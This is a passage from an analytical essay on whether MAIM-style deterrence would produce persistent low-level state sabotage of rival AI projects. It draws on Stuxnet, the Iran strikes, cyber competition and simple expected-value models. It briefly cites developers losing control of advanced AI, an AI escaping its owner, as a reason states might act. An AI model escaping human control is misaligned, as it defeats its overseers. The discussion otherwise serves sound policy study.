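If they are right, rivals could learn the rules through continual low-level sabotage, and a government could use it with less fear of escalation. But in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (2018), Fischerkeller described the competition as "still maturing" and accepted that rivals might disagree about which operations were acceptable. James Miller and Neal Pollard, replying in Lawfare, welcomed the emphasis on learning but disputed that there could be an agreed competition in cyberspace alone.

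Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, argue that the strategy has failed by its own standard. (Snyder here is Jack Snyder of Columbia University, not Glenn Snyder.) Eight years after it began, they see no obvious fall in the number or severity of attacks by states, and the consequences of those attacks keep getting worse. They attribute one of the steepest drops in hostile activity, China's reduced theft of American companies' secrets, to sustained political pressure from the Obama administration rather than to the strategy.

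Healey and Snyder also explain why rivals may learn the wrong lessons. Tacit bargaining works when both sides recognise the same moves as violations, and the main cyber powers don't. According to American intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin believed the United States was behind both the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, and the Olympic doping scandal. He interfered in the 2016 American election partly in response. Americans saw this as an unprovoked attack and intensified their own operations.

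The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Fischerkeller and Harknett mainly expect the competition to stay below war, and so far it mostly has. Healey and Snyder want to see fewer and milder attacks. A rivalry can stay below war without attacks becoming fewer or milder, as the paradox predicts. The lack of a visible decline in attacks also doesn't prove that persistent engagement is useless, because attacks might have grown faster without it.

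Healey and Snyder's point about rivals' aims is more damaging to the theory. They distinguish a balanced competition, in which nobody seeks supremacy, from a competition for dominance. In a balanced competition, each side can get most of what it wants without escalating, so prudence can keep it within limits. In a competition for dominance, losing means submitting to the other side, so both have reason to run larger risks before they give way, as the great powers did in repeated crises between 1905 and 1914. MAIM is about rivals who fear that kind of loss, so the relatively calm record of espionage and disruption may be a poor guide to how they would behave.

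### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Iran is a better match on this point, because its enemies thought its project could change the balance of power. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed. Lightly enriched uranium can fuel a power station, and highly enriched uranium can go into a bomb, which Iran has always denied wanting.

Between about 2007 and 2010, the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said it had affected only a limited number of centrifuges. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, a report by the Institute for Science and International Security, compared his claim with inspectors' centrifuge counts in the quarterly reports of the International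 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It found that, if Stuxnet did hit Natanz, the counts implied far more serious damage. The 1,000 centrifuges in the title were roughly a tenth of those installed.

The effect on Iran's progress was smaller. In a later assessment the Iran Times quotes, the institute concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Part of the delay came from Iran's own precautions. Its engineers probably didn't know why the centrifuges were breaking, and they shut down many of them for months.

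Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued that the Stuxnet attack may have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's summary of her analysis, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), the attack revealed weaknesses that Iran could then fix, and both the number of centrifuges and the level of enrichment rose after its discovery. These increases show that the setback was temporary, but not that the attack helped Iran, since the programme might have grown even faster without it.

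According to Healey and Jervis, Iran's cyber operations focused almost entirely on dissidents before Stuxnet. Afterwards, Iran raced to build up its cyber forces. It went on to disrupt the websites of American banks, but it did not respond to Stuxnet with open military force.

### From sabotage to war

Attackers also killed at least four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Iran blamed Israel. In February 2012, bombers targeted Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia. Israel blamed Iran, which denied it. In 2015, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and major sabotage resumed in 2020.

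| Attack | What Iran did afterwards |
|---|---|
| July 2020: explosion at a centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz | Announced a replacement inside a nearby mountain |
| November 2020: killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist | Passed a law requiring 20% enrichment and less access for inspectors |
| April 2021: explosion and blackout at Natanz | Began enriching to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that weapons normally use |
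| June 2025: Israeli and then American air strikes | Fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, then suspended cooperation with the IAEA |

The physical attacks did more visible damage than Stuxnet. Zetter reports in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that the 2020 explosion destroyed about three-quarters of the newly opened assembly plant. Yet by the time Israel attacked openly on 13 June 2025, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

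A much larger war began in late February 2026 with strikes by the United States and Israel, which Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) calls "massive US-Israeli strikes". Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was among the dead. In June the United States and Iran reached a preliminary deal to end the fighting and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Officials Say* reported on 27 June that they had still exchanged further attacks after the deal before agreeing to stop.

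Bombing had not ended the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme either. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the draft deal required Iran at a minimum to dilute its enriched uranium, so Iran evidently still had some. A week later, the head of the IAEA signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran insisted they could come only after a final agreement, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

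### Did sabotage replace open force, delay it or lead to it?

For about fifteen years, sabotage looked like a substitute for war. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that American officials had hoped Stuxnet would help dissuade Israel from bombing Iran. Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites until 2025, but Stuxnet's direct physical damage seems too small to explain such a long delay. Diplomacy, American opposition to a strike and fear of Iranian retaliation must explain much of it. Sabotage may still have helped by giving Israeli leaders an alternative to attacking.

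The case that sabotage led to war rests on how Iran responded. After the attacks of 2020 and 2021, it enriched uranium to higher levels, moved work underground and restricted inspections. Each step made the programme look more threatening and made covert sabotage less likely to be enough, which strengthened the argument for bombing. But Iran was already exceeding the limits of the 2015 agreement before the 2020 explosion, so the American withdrawal from that agreement probably deserves much of the blame. Iran may also have wanted to enrich to 60% anyway and used the blackout as a justification.

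The timing of the 2025 attack suggests another cause, which is that bombing Iran had become less dangerous. In 2024, Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that was Iran's most powerful ally, and damaged Iran's air defences. Israel and Iran also attacked each other openly for the first time that year, so a direct attack was no longer unprecedented. This fits Lindsay's view that covert options appeal most while deterrence holds. On this reading, fear of retaliation had kept Israel to covert action against Iran's nuclear programme, and Israel turned to open bombing when that fear declined.

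Sabotage therefore substituted for open force while open force looked too risky. It gained some time, although nobody can say how much. It probably also contributed to the later war, mainly by changing how Iran ran its nuclear programme. The record doesn't show a simple spiral in which each covert attack provoked a slightly larger one until the two sides were at war.

Bombing a nuclear site has not always led to war, either. In 2007 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar and then, as Sukin and Hedgecock note, stayed silent about it for more than a decade. Syria did not retaliate, probably in part because Israel's silence let the Syrian government play down the attack and avoid pressure to respond. Even a military attack may therefore go unanswered if both governments prefer to say little about it.

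### Why Iran is an imperfect test

Iran had no nuclear weapon. It could fire missiles, arm allied groups and threaten shipping, which made its enemies hesitate, but it could not destroy Israel or the United States. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and the United States has thousands. The conflict therefore lacked the mutual vulnerability that the paradox requires, and it lacked stability at the nuclear level. Iran also had no way to set back a comparable Israeli or American project, so it retaliated against banks and other targets.

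If the victim had nuclear weapons, its enemies would have much more to fear from open strikes, so they might continue the sabotage for longer and never move to bombing, even after years of failure. The paradox predicts this, but the Iranian case can't confirm it, because Israel and the United States were able to bomb Iran without risking a nuclear response.

The cyber record has the opposite weakness. Many of the rivals in it do have nuclear weapons, but most of their operations threaten nothing that a government would go to war over. A state that discovers foreign spies in its email can repair the damage and spy in return. None of the 433 recorded incidents scored above six out of ten, so they are little help in predicting whether a state would be as patient with an attack on a project that it thought would decide its future.

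## Do threats against AI projects have the structure the paradox needs?

The stability–instability paradox needs an escalation ladder with a top rung that both sides fear and lower rungs that seem separate enough from it to use. In a nuclear rivalry, the top rung is clearly nuclear war. Under MAIM, it could be either nuclear war, which is where the ladder ends if states keep climbing, or the loss of a country's AI project, which is the direct threat. A March 2025 forum post invoked the paradox against MAIM but did not say which top rung it would depend on, and mostly argued that the rewards of superintelligence would tempt states to race anyway.

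### If the top rung is nuclear war

The United States and China can already do each other unacceptable harm with nuclear weapons, so the paradox would apply to them even without MAIM. MAIM adds survival as a motive for interfering with a rival's data centres, which a government might otherwise do for some modest advantage.

The most severe attacks on AI projects look hard to use. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, Michael Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that even a cyberattack could be dangerous, because the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging one with a nuclear strike. China's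 leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

These are arguments against MAIM, since they suggest that its most serious threats aren't believable. But they are also reasons to expect low-level sabotage, because a state that strongly wants to hold back a rival and has no usable way to do it openly can still resort to covert, small-scale attacks.

Those rungs do seem fairly separate from the top. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that rivals already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside the accepted rules. The gap between cyberattacks and missile strikes may be especially wide for China. Its long-range missiles apparently give it no way to launch a conventional strike that the United States would know was not nuclear, so the rung for physical attack is very close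 to the one for nuclear war. The separation isn't perfect, though, because AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, and the victim may see an attack on it as more serious than the attacker intended.

Fear of the upper rungs can push a state towards the lower ones. As a rough illustration, suppose that nuclear war is a loss of 1,000, as in the earlier examples, and domination by a rival is a loss of 800. Covert sabotage halves the chance that the rival's project leads to domination, at a 0.5% risk of nuclear war. A missile strike ends the project, at a 10% risk of nuclear war. If the project has less than a 1.25% chance of leading to domination, the state does best to leave it alone. Above about 24%, it does best to strike. In between, sabotage is best. If the risk from a missile strike doubles to 20%, the upper limit rises to about 49%, so sabotage is the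 best choice over a much wider range.

The example assumes that nuclear war will remain just as frightening, which *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, questions. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees with the paper in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that even very advanced AI would not make a disarming first strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power, or provide a perfect defence against its missiles. Nobody could test such an operation under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering its weapons.

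If Fearon is right, mutual nuclear vulnerability will survive superintelligence, but a rival's superintelligence is also less of a threat to national survival, so the motive for sabotage is weaker. If he is wrong, the motive is strong, but mutual vulnerability lasts only until one state's project succeeds, and a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to escalate while it still can. The paradox therefore fits best between these cases, when a government trusts nuclear deterrence today but is unsure whether it will hold in a few years. This depends on what the government believes, even if it is mistaken. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders may attack because they expect a breakthrough that is technically impossible.

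### If the top rung is losing the project

The other possibility is that each side fears losing its own AI project, much as each superpower feared losing its cities. But losing a project would be far less severe than losing cities.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made this objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), within days of MAIM's publication. They argued that even a believable threat might not deter, because a state that halts its AI development faces "essentially the same costs" as one whose rivals attack it. It loses the programme either way, whereas a state that races has a chance of keeping it.

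Suppose a state values success at 100 and loses 5 by racing, whether or not it succeeds. If sabotage would otherwise leave the state no worse off than giving up, rivals need more than a 95% chance of stopping the project to make racing unattractive. If failure also brought 100 units of further damage, they would need more than a 47.5% chance. MAD never required such a high chance of retaliation, because a nuclear attacker could expect to end up far worse off than if it had done nothing.

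A state doesn't always lose as much by giving up its project as it would by being attacked. MAIM is meant to deter bids for dominance, above all an intelligence recursion, rather than all AI development. A state that stays clear of the red line could keep its data centres and an ordinary AI industry, while a state that crosses it might lose both to a missile strike. An attack high on the ladder can therefore do much more harm than giving up would, but one low on the ladder can do much less. A government choosing between abandoning a project and finishing it three months late will probably accept the delay, so the objection is strongest against threats of low-level attacks, which are the ones states are most likely to make.

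David Abecassis sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rival must believe that the deterring state has both the ability and the will to act. The threatened consequences must outweigh the rival's net gain from the unwanted action, and the rival must respond to incentives.

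Abecassis thinks that red lines are MAIM's main weakness. AI gets better at research gradually, as part of its general improvement, so a developer can approach a recursion in small steps without ever clearly starting one. Monitoring is also difficult, and MAIM's solution looks circular because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could escape the circle by threatening things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but Abecassis knows of no precedent for this and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

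The conditions about ability and cost matter more for the paradox. Deterrence by denial convinces a rival that its action will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that even success would leave it worse off. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial, which strategists often consider more stable than punishment. But Abecassis doubts that sabotage can deny a rival much. Developers can return to an earlier version of a damaged system, and malware that destroys hardware may reach only a small share of it, as Stuxnet did. If sabotage only delays a project and the prize is world dominance, rivals may also have to threaten punishment and accept the greater danger of escalation.

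Governments are often more cautious than a calculation of average gains would suggest, which works in MAIM's favour. A leader might decline to stake a huge investment on a project that rivals would probably wreck. But Abecassis adds that fear of a rival's success could make the same leader reckless.

Abecassis has also watched two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, in which players representing the United States and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other's projects. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. He calls this "a stable dynamic" and says that he has not yet seen sabotage, or even missile strikes, halt AI development in such a game. The sample is small, as he acknowledges, and players risk nothing by sabotaging a pretend data centre. Still, this pattern of persistent low-level conflict without all-out war is very close to what the paradox predicts.

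The loss of AI projects might work as a top rung if it deterred all-out sabotage. A state whose AI project was crippled would still have the intelligence services, cyber forces and missiles to attack its rival's data centres, so it could usually respond in kind. If both sides valued their projects highly, each might limit itself to slowing the other's project rather than crippling it. This would be roughly equivalent to mutual vulnerability, with data centres in place of cities. But MAIM is meant to deter the projects themselves.

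A threat against AI projects would also restrain only states that have valuable projects to lose. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects because it can't otherwise compete in AI. A threat to disable Russian data centres would not worry the Russian government much, so nuclear war is the only plausible highest level of escalation between Russia and the United States.

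### Where MAIM departs from MAD

Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that make MAD work, and they doubt that MAIM has any of them in the same form.

| What makes MAD work | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is a clear red line | No single step in AI development is equally clear |
| The victim can see the attack coming | Rivals may hide AI projects or misjudge how dangerous they are |
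| The victim knows who attacked | Attackers could use AI to imitate other states, or leave nobody clearly responsible |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Unknown, because nobody knows what attacks by advanced AI would look like |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild or move elsewhere |
| States rarely lose control of their weapons | Developers might lose control of advanced AI |
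| Both sides understand all of this | Governments have not yet adopted MAIM's logic |

Of the differences in the table, attribution is the weakest objection to MAIM. It concerns attacks that use AI, whereas a state enforcing MAIM mainly needs to know whose project it is stopping, and the owner of a large data centre is relatively easy to identify. The saboteur may be harder to identify, which makes low-level attacks safer for the attacker than they would be in an open border war like Kargil.

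The possibility of losing control of an AI makes doing nothing risky. A nuclear missile stays in its silo until somebody launches it, so a Cold War government that did nothing during a crisis was no worse off the next day. An AI project keeps advancing while its rivals wait, and it might escape its owner's control. A state that has decided against a missile strike therefore has an extra reason to try something milder.

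Mazarr objects more fundamentally that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Secure second strikes let each Cold War government wait. Under MAIM, each side deters the other by being ready to attack first, and it can't wait too long. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it might be able to prevent the attack and so nullify the other side's threat.

The situation resembles the 1950s, when the superpowers' bombers were vulnerable, except that the signs of danger would be even harder to read. Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's progress with near paranoia.

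If the balance under MAIM is unstable, Snyder's version of the paradox does not apply, because it starts from a stable balance at the highest level of conflict. An unstable balance should make governments wary of small attacks too, as Kroenig and Trager's model predicts for states with vulnerable nuclear arsenals. MAIM nevertheless calls for governments to use small attacks. Sabotage could then be common, and each act could carry a real danger of war.

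But Mazarr also gives reasons to doubt that the trigger would be so sensitive. He expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment would let one state dominate the rest. If governments shared that view, none would think it faced a last chance to attack. Mazarr concludes that restraint and resilience would serve them better than threats. Yet slow, uneven progress also suits low-level sabotage, because a worried government could answer each step with a small act of interference even if no single step would justify a missile strike.

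### Sabotage as a means of enforcement

Snyder and Jervis saw small conflicts as an unwelcome by-product of nuclear stability. MAD would have been no weaker if the superpowers had given up proxy wars. Under MAIM, however, states enforce the rules through actions short of open attack. A government that gave up those actions would have to either tolerate a rival's bid for dominance or move straight to open attack.

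It would therefore be hard to tell whether MAIM was working. If a year passed without sabotage, the threat might have deterred every dangerous project, or nobody might have been enforcing it. Frequent sabotage could mean strict enforcement, or that each side was using MAIM as an excuse to hold back a competitor, and the damage would look the same to the engineers repairing it. Probing, as used so far, aims at some gain. A state that delays its rival by three months gains three months whatever its reasons, so enforcing MAIM and probing for an advantage can be the same act.

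Abecassis's essay for MIRI identifies two uses for an escalation ladder that encourage this confusion. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down, and this signalling should end once the rival has understood the message. It also lets a state that doesn't know how well its methods work try the mild ones first to find out whether it needs stronger ones. That trial and error could go on for as long as the project does.

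States might also sabotage each other for reasons unrelated to the fear of extreme escalation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. When the game is played only once, both countries choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. If real governments face a similar choice, nuclear stability would explain why sabotage doesn't lead to war, but not why it happens.

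### Does the reply from MAIM's defenders meet the objection?

Hendrycks and Khoja think most of these critics are applying the wrong test. They argue that a state does not need a second strike to disable a project that threatens it. They also argue that sabotage can deter without being attributable, because a government that expects somebody to wreck its bid for dominance has a reason not to make the bid, even if it would never learn who was responsible. They add that MAD has succeeded although events have often strained its assumptions.

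Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that MAIM creates the tension. They argue that rivals would fear a state close to superintelligence whether or not anyone had named the resulting standoff. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would still push rivals towards early or mistaken attacks, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war. MAIM's proposals are meant to make this situation more orderly through agreed escalation ladders, discussions of red lines, and verification. Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", and say that this describes the pursuit of total dominance instead.

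Proponents of MAIM argue that it would still be useful even if a determined state raced anyway. Threats tied to an intelligence recursion would make that route riskier and might steer developers towards safer ones. A state that continued would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If it ignored its rivals' early interventions and refused to negotiate, those rivals would have good evidence of its intentions before considering more drastic action.

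They think red lines need not be exact, because they expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think governments could clarify their limits by talking to each other or, as a last resort, through early sabotage.

This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM isn't MAD. It also weakens the argument that halting is as bad for a state as being attacked, because a threat can change how a state pursues AI without persuading it to stop. But Hendrycks and Khoja mostly concede the point about low-level sabotage. They expect states to use limited attacks and see them as part of how MAIM works. They disagree with the critics about whether this is a drawback.

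The best defence of MAIM is that sabotage without agreed rules might be just as frequent and more dangerous, since intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. That may be true, but MAIM would also make sabotage easier. Its defenders want international norms to become more accepting of attacks on dangerous projects, which would reduce the political consequences for the attacker. They also want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, which would leave those projects easier to attack. Even if superintelligence is the source of the tension, these policies would affect how often states resorted to sabotage.

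Two parts of the reply also conflict. Sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who did it, but it needs attribution to convey much of a message. A developer whose systems fail for no obvious reason may not realise that anyone has attacked it, let alone who did it or which line it crossed. To use sabotage as a warning, a state has to give up some of the secrecy that made the lower rungs safe. It could tell the rival privately, but the rival would then have a grievance against a known attacker.

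Hendrycks and Khoja's evidence for vague threats has a similar weakness. They point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. This suggests that vague threats can deter very large attacks. But rival states have carried out hundreds of smaller cyber operations over the same period. If deterrence under MAIM worked the same way, it could prevent the worst attacks on rival states' AI projects but not constant minor ones.

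Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or open attack, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China causes such a delay and the United States carries on.

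Delaney counts only attacks that cause at least six months' delay, so the remaining 58% includes any future in which China repeatedly interferes with American projects but delays them by only a month or two in total. MAIM would have failed in that case, since the United States would still be racing towards superintelligence, but low-level sabotage would be happening anyway.

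## Would states sabotage each other's AI projects continually?

Governments would keep sabotaging each other's AI projects only if each act seemed worth the risk and their spies had no better use for the same access.

### What a small attack has to offer

A covert operation costs very little compared with the data centres it might disrupt. The victim may not respond if it doesn't notice the operation or can't tell who carried it out. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that the United States, China and Russia might all threaten sabotage if a rival came close to superintelligence first.

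Even a short delay can matter when the race is close. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, considers how rivalry between the United States and China would change if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks) were imminent or already here. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, Stokes cites an estimate that American models are only months ahead of Chinese ones. A three-month delay would use up most of a four-month lead but little of a two-year one.

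Intelligence services also already have some of the access they would need for sabotage. CSIS's *Red Kraken* cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed hacking group that kept long-term access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems, apparently to prepare for disrupting them in a crisis. Data centres depend on power and communications, so a government could use some of this access against an AI project with little extra effort. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that a national AI project built from today's supply chains might contain components that China had tampered with. Moving production to the United States would take years.

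According to Stokes, a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Stokes considers military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, as quoted in a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Together, these two judgements follow the reasoning of the stability–instability paradox.

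### One act and ten acts

Suppose a covert act has a 30% chance of a gain worth 10 and a 10% chance that the victim traces it. The average gain is 3, and the average loss is a tenth of the harm that the victim's response would do to the attacker. The act is therefore worthwhile unless that harm exceeds 30, three times the value of a complete success. Victims of cyberattacks have mostly responded mildly, at least in public, so a government might well expect less harm than that.

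If the victim has a 10% chance of tracing each act of sabotage, the chance that it traces none of ten acts is 0.9^10, or about 35%. It therefore has about a 65% chance of tracing at least one. A state can't rely on deniability throughout a campaign, even if it can for a single act.

This doesn't automatically make a campaign a bad bet, because the gains add up too. If the victim punishes only the acts it has traced, ten acts pay whenever one does. But a government that catches a rival once will probably look again at its other unexplained failures, and it may blame the rival for all of them. Suppose the response costs the attacker 10 for each act that the victim blames on it:

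| Number of acts | Chance that the victim traces at least one | Average gain | Average cost if the victim punishes only the acts it traces | Average cost if tracing one act exposes them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 19% | 6 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 27% | 9 | 3 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 41% | 15 | 5 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 65% | 30 | 10 | 65.1 |

If tracing one act of sabotage exposes all the others, the attacker does best to stop after two, and its losses exceed its gains if it carries out four or more. These figures assume that every act is equally hard to trace and that the victim responds only after the campaign ends. Investigators would probably learn from each incident, which would make later acts riskier.

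A state that sabotages its rival year after year must therefore expect the rival to tolerate the attacks even after working out who is responsible. Iran's enemies could expect this for a long time, partly because they had no comparable project for Iran to sabotage in return. The United States and China both have AI projects, so each would have to expect retaliation against its own.

### Stealing instead of breaking

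A spy who can damage a rival's AI project can often copy something from it instead. A stolen model or training method helps the spy's state advance its own project, whereas damage only slows the rival down. Sabotage may also end further theft, because the victim will investigate and might find the spy.

Suppose an intelligence service has access to a rival's laboratory that yields secrets worth 2 units a month. If it expects to keep that access for another year, the access is worth 24. Sabotage with an average gain of 3 is then a mistake if the resulting investigation has more than a 12.5% chance of ending the access. But if the rival is two months from finishing its project, the remaining access is worth only 4, and sabotage is worthwhile unless the chance of losing the access is above 75%. Delaying the rival may also be worth more by then.

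On this reasoning, rivals would spy on each other's projects continually and save most of their sabotage for the end of the race. Sabotage would then be less steady than the paradox suggests but more dangerous, because the attacks would come when both governments were most afraid of losing.

A state needs large numbers of advanced chips to make much use of a stolen frontier model, so a state with few chips gains less from theft and has relatively more reason to commit sabotage. The United States may face a different obstacle to theft. Guancha reports that Stokes admitted the American government and its intelligence agencies have not, for decades, been organised to obtain technical secrets through espionage.

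### Does anyone believe in the prize?

A government has little reason to sabotage a bid for superintelligence if it thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. They think this complacency is dangerous in other ways but may make a preventive war less likely.

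Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a preventive attack would work. Cyberattacks might not be enough to eliminate a rival's AI programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity", but they don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and either government might take a similar risk to stop its rival gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

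These doubts give governments much less reason to refrain from low-level sabotage. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence might still want to delay a competitor's AI industry by three months for ordinary commercial and military advantage. A small attack can be worthwhile without eliminating the programme. Disbelief could therefore keep governments from escalating to major attacks without making minor ones any less tempting.

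CNAS's report describes China's approach to AGI as a messy mix that is still developing. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. The report also argues that the first state to build AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail. If leaders on both sides came to think this way, they would see less value in delaying a rival by a few months, and so have less motive for sabotage.

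### Barnett and Scher's "Threat of Sabotage"

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario called "Threat of Sabotage", in which governments take the danger of AI seriously and rely on sabotage to contain it. AI advances slowly because countries threaten to interfere with each other's projects. The paper leaves open how much sabotage would actually happen, since the threat alone might be enough.

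The scenario requires security at the main AI projects to be strong enough to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the technology, but weak enough for rival states to see what is going on and interfere. Barnett and Scher think visibility and the potential for sabotage are both probably high at present, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

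Ordinary commercial precautions could force a rival to attack more often or more severely to cause the same delay. A developer that improves its security against thieves will usually make sabotage by foreign states harder too. Spreading computers over many sites would also reduce the damage from any one attack, at least for work that doesn't need all the chips in one place.

Barnett and Scher rate the scenario against three alternatives:

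| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI together, and eventually do | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races for global dominance in AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries hold AI back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

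These are judgements, and Barnett and Scher work for MIRI, which wants an international halt, so it is unsurprising that they rate the halt best. In the last two rows, they think threats of sabotage would make AI itself safer than light regulation would, but with a higher risk of war. They want such a regime to lead to an agreement that states can verify.

### Spying, theft and disruption so far

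Espionage is the best-documented hostile activity against AI companies. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres, and a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage in January 2026. For that offence, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that hackers it suspected were based in China had tried and failed to compromise its employees with malicious emails.

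*America's Superintelligence Project* judges that foreign powers, including China, have probably penetrated the leading American laboratories. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo describes the same report's warning about the new data centres that American companies are building, and says its authors circulated an unredacted version inside the White House. The claim about the laboratories is an informed guess about operations that both sides try to hide, and the data centres' vulnerability is not evidence that anyone has broken into them.

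There is less public evidence about theft of complete models. The best-known accusations involve distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation requires only the access a customer has, and OpenAI's complaint was against a company, so the case is little evidence of what intelligence services have taken.

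Disruption is even harder to attribute to a state. DeepSeek said the same month that its services were under large-scale malicious attack, and Chinese state media traced some of the activity to internet addresses in the United States. Attackers often route their traffic through other countries, so the addresses don't identify who was responsible. The attacks also affected DeepSeek's public service, which a developer can lose for a few days without falling behind in research.

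There is no well-known public case of a state sabotaging the training of a frontier model. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still described cyberattacks on a rival's AI programme as something states might try. But successful covert sabotage would leave little public trace, since even a company that noticed it might keep quiet to protect its reputation or at its government's request. The lack of a known case is therefore good evidence that nobody has openly used sabotage as a warning, as MAIM envisages, but only weak evidence that nobody has tried it in secret.

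### Data centres in the 2026 Iran war

However, states have attacked data centres openly. In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to an AWS statement reported by Fortune (2026), drones "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The attacks interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. They are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

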